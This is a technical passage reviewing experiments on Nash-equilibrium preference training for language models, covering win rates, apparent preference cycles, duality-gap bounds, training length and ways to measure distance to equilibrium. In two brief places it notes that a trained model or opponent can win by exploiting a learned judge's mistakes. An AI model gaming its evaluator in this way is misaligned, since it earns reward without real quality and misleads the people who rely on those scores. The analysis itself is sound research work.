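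MPO without self-play also did worse. With the same number of prompts, it reached a cost of −4.2, close to the −3.8 of a single self-play round. GPT-4o preferred it to the starting model on only 30% of questions, compared with 80% after three rounds of self-play. These percentages fit a test of 83 questions, so a few answers can account for the difference between two rounds. This result and the best response in the Nash-MD table suggest that training against a fixed, weak opponent stops helping early. That is a good argument for self-play, but it doesn't show that self-play converges.

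Wang and colleagues measured the general ability of Llama-3-8B on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a set of six benchmarks. The average score rose from 33.2 before training to 34.0 after four rounds, though the score on one benchmark fell by 1.5 points. These benchmarks have right answers, so they measure whether preference training improved or damaged the model's abilities, not how close the model is to an equilibrium.

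ONPO has the clearest gains according to an independent judge. On AlpacaEval 2, it scored 42.8% to INPO's 35.3% with Mistral-7B, and 48.6% to 44.2% with Llama-3-8B. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user questions, it beat INPO with Mistral but trailed it with Llama, 36.4% to 37.0%. Zhang and colleagues write that these results align with their better bound on the duality gap, but that bound covers the mixture of policies, and they tested the last policy. The optimistic bound, 4D/T, is also smaller than the ordinary bound, √(2D/T), only when the number of iterations T is greater than 8D, where D is the largest divergence of a rival from the starting model. If D is 10, that takes more than 80 iterations. The better scores must have another explanation, perhaps that two regressions per batch fit the data more closely than one.

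### Is there a cycle in the win rates?

Zhou and colleagues describe their judge as non-transitive because MPO does worse than Nash-MD against the reference model (70–72% versus 73%) but beats Nash-MD directly (51–54%). But MPO and Nash-MD both beat the reference, so there is no cycle, which would require the reference to beat MPO.

The pattern can arise even if every response has a single score. Suppose the reference's responses always have a Bradley–Terry score of 0, model A's always have a score of 1, and model B's have a score of 3 half the time and 0 the other half. A beats the reference 73.1% of the time and B beats it 72.6% of the time, but B beats A 57.5% of the time. B's excellent responses gain little against the reference because A already beats it easily. A one-point difference against the reference is also within the sampling error.

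All the pairwise results that Zhou and colleagues report fit a single ranking: EGPO, MPO, Nash-MD, mirror descent, Online IPO, the policy gradient version of Nash-MD, and the reference.

The Nash-MD results contain a cycle. With PaLM 2 Large as the judge, self-play beats the averaged Nash-EMA network with β = 0.9995 in 51.2% of comparisons, that network beats RLHF in 51.0%, and RLHF beats self-play in 51.1%. Each of these margins is about half the sampling error, so the three models are probably equally good. The model with weight 0.125 beats all three.

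Cycling during training would show up in comparisons between checkpoints of the same run. In the running example with η = 1, the policies after 6, 12 and 18 steps of plain self-play beat the policy from six steps earlier 55%, 54% and 56% of the time, respectively. But the policy from step 18 wins only 48% of the time against the starting policy. A developer who compared each new checkpoint only with the previous one would see steady progress. Zhou and colleagues' table omits comparisons between checkpoints of the same method, and Liu and colleagues' tables include only one checkpoint per method, so neither can show this pattern.

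Nash-MD's summaries beat the starting model's 98% of the time, so training mostly removes responses that are clearly worse. Plain self-play also learns to avoid such responses. Any cycles would be among the remaining good responses, where these experiments hardly test how the methods differ.

### What it means to use the training judge

The judge defines the game, so the training judge is the right one for testing whether a model has reached that game's equilibrium. Liu and colleagues deliberately reused it to keep the experiment controlled. The drawback is that a model can win by exploiting the judge's mistakes, which is a risk with any learned judge.

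The Nash-MD tables show how much the choice of judge can matter. The self-play model scores 74.1% against the RLHF model in the training judge's table and 48.9% in PaLM 2 Large's. Some of the difference may come from the KL penalty, which only the first figure includes, and some from the RLHF model having trained on a different reward model. But the first table alone would make self-play look far better than RLHF, while PaLM 2 Large, the stronger judge, rates them about equal.

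Evaluations by independent judges such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o can show that people would probably prefer the trained model, as they do for ONPO and MPO. They don't test convergence, because a policy at the equilibrium of the game defined by the training judge need not score best with a different judge. Experiments therefore need the training judge to test convergence and an independent judge to test quality.

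### Were the runs long enough?

For mirror descent on the regularized game with τ = 0.1, the contraction bound guarantees that the divergence from π_τ halves about every 70 steps at the largest step size it allows. It would guarantee a reduction of only 34% over the 42 iterations of the longest COMAL runs, and 3% over INPO's usual three iterations.

The actual penalty was much weaker. The INPO run with the weaker penalty used τ ≈ 0.0007, at which the same bound halves about every 1.6 million steps. For Nash-MD, the bound after 10,000 steps at τ = 0.008 is 12.5 nats. This bound assumes exact steps, but each step in the experiment was a single gradient update.

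These bounds are pessimistic, as the running example showed, and one COMAL iteration may move the model further than one step in the theorem. The models may therefore have converged, even though the theory gives no reason to expect it in so few iterations. Ten epochs of EGPO contain far more than ten updates, because each gradient step is an update.

MPO's rounds are a different unit, since each represents a whole regularized game. In the running example, three rounds that solved their games exactly at τ = 0.2 would reduce the divergence from the true equilibrium to about a ninth of its starting value. But MPO keeps the opponent fixed during a round, so its rounds don't solve those games.

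Computing time helps explain why runs are short. Liu and colleagues needed about five hours per iteration on eight GPUs for a model with only 1.5 billion parameters, so 42 iterations take nearly nine days. At that speed, the 702 steps that guarantee a thousandfold reduction at τ = 0.1 would take almost five months.

### How to measure the distance to equilibrium

Zhou and colleagues and Chen and colleagues calculated the duality gap exactly for their neural policies, because a game with 100 responses has only 100 candidates for the best opponent. For a language model that isn't possible, but any particular opponent gives a lower bound, since the gap of a policy π is at least

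2 · (P(opponent ≻ π) − 1/2).

If a rival wins 60% of comparisons, the gap is at least 0.2. A rival that wins fewer than half gives no information about the gap. In the Nash-MD experiments, with PaLM 2 Large as the judge, the model with weight 0.125 beats the self-play model 59.2% of the time, so the self-play model has a gap of at least 0.18. The strongest rival to COMAL's last checkpoint in the table wins 45.5%, so the bound is zero. We would see this result if the checkpoint were at an equilibrium, but also if nobody had tested it against a strong enough opponent.

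For methods that keep a KL penalty, losing to a rival shows that the final model is not the regularized equilibrium π_τ only if the rival's win rate exceeds 50% by more than τ for each extra nat of KL divergence from the reference. COMAL's last checkpoint beats INPO's 56.8% of the time. With τ ≈ 0.0007, INPO's final model could be π_τ only if COMAL's is about 100 nats further from the reference, which log-probabilities of sampled responses would show.

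Another check needs only the reference model. The formula for win rates against π_τ implies that

P(π_τ ≻ μ) = 1/2 + τ · [KL(π_τ‖μ) + KL(μ‖π_τ)].

EGPO's best checkpoint beats the reference 77.4% of the time at τ = 0.1. If that checkpoint is at the regularized equilibrium, the KL divergences between it and the reference, one in each direction, must add up to 2.74 nats. A developer can check this by estimating both from samples. A higher win rate against the reference doesn't necessarily mean the model is closer to that equilibrium. In the running example, always answering c beats the reference more often than π_τ does, but it loses badly to a.

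Without a penalty, every response that an equilibrium policy gives must win exactly half of its comparisons against the policy. A developer could draw several responses to each prompt, use one set of comparisons to pick the best, and then test that response against fresh samples from the policy. If it wins clearly more than half, the policy isn't at an equilibrium. COMAL and ONPO already compare several responses to each prompt when they build their training data, so the test would add little computation. It can rule out an equilibrium but can't confirm one, because a model that always gives the same response passes it.

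The nearest substitute for the full duality gap is to train an opponent, as Savcı did for board games. For a language model, the procedure would be:

1. Freeze the final model.
2. Train a copy to win comparisons against it, with the same judge and without a KL penalty.
3. Measure the copy's win rate on new prompts.

Because the opponent no longer changes, step 2 is ordinary reinforcement learning with a fixed reward, so preference cycles can't make the training cycle. For a method that keeps a penalty, the copy should be trained with the same penalty, and its payoff in the regularized game gives a lower bound on the final model's shortfall. Training the copy probably takes about as much compute as the original training run. The results for Nash-MD, COMAL and EGPO include no opponent trained against a final model.

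In the Nash-MD experiments, the best response was trained only against the starting model. Yet according to the training judge, it won only 93.3% of comparisons with that model, the lowest rate of all 13 trained models, while the model with weight 0.125 won 98.6%. Munos and colleagues suggest that the best response overfitted to the starting model, but overfitting would have raised its score with the training judge against that model. More likely, training failed to find the true best response. A policy that already wins nearly every comparison gets almost the same reward whatever it does, which gives training little signal for improving it.

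A single trained opponent can therefore underestimate a weakness by several points. It should do better against a strong final model, because its win rate starts near 50% and each improvement changes the reward. Training several opponents from different starting points, and also testing earlier checkpoints and other methods' final models, would tighten the bound. The bound is the highest win rate among all of these, measured on prompts not used to select the winning opponent.

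An opponent trained without a penalty may also win by exploiting the judge's mistakes. Having people or a stronger judge compare the same responses would show whether the weakness is in the policy or the judge.
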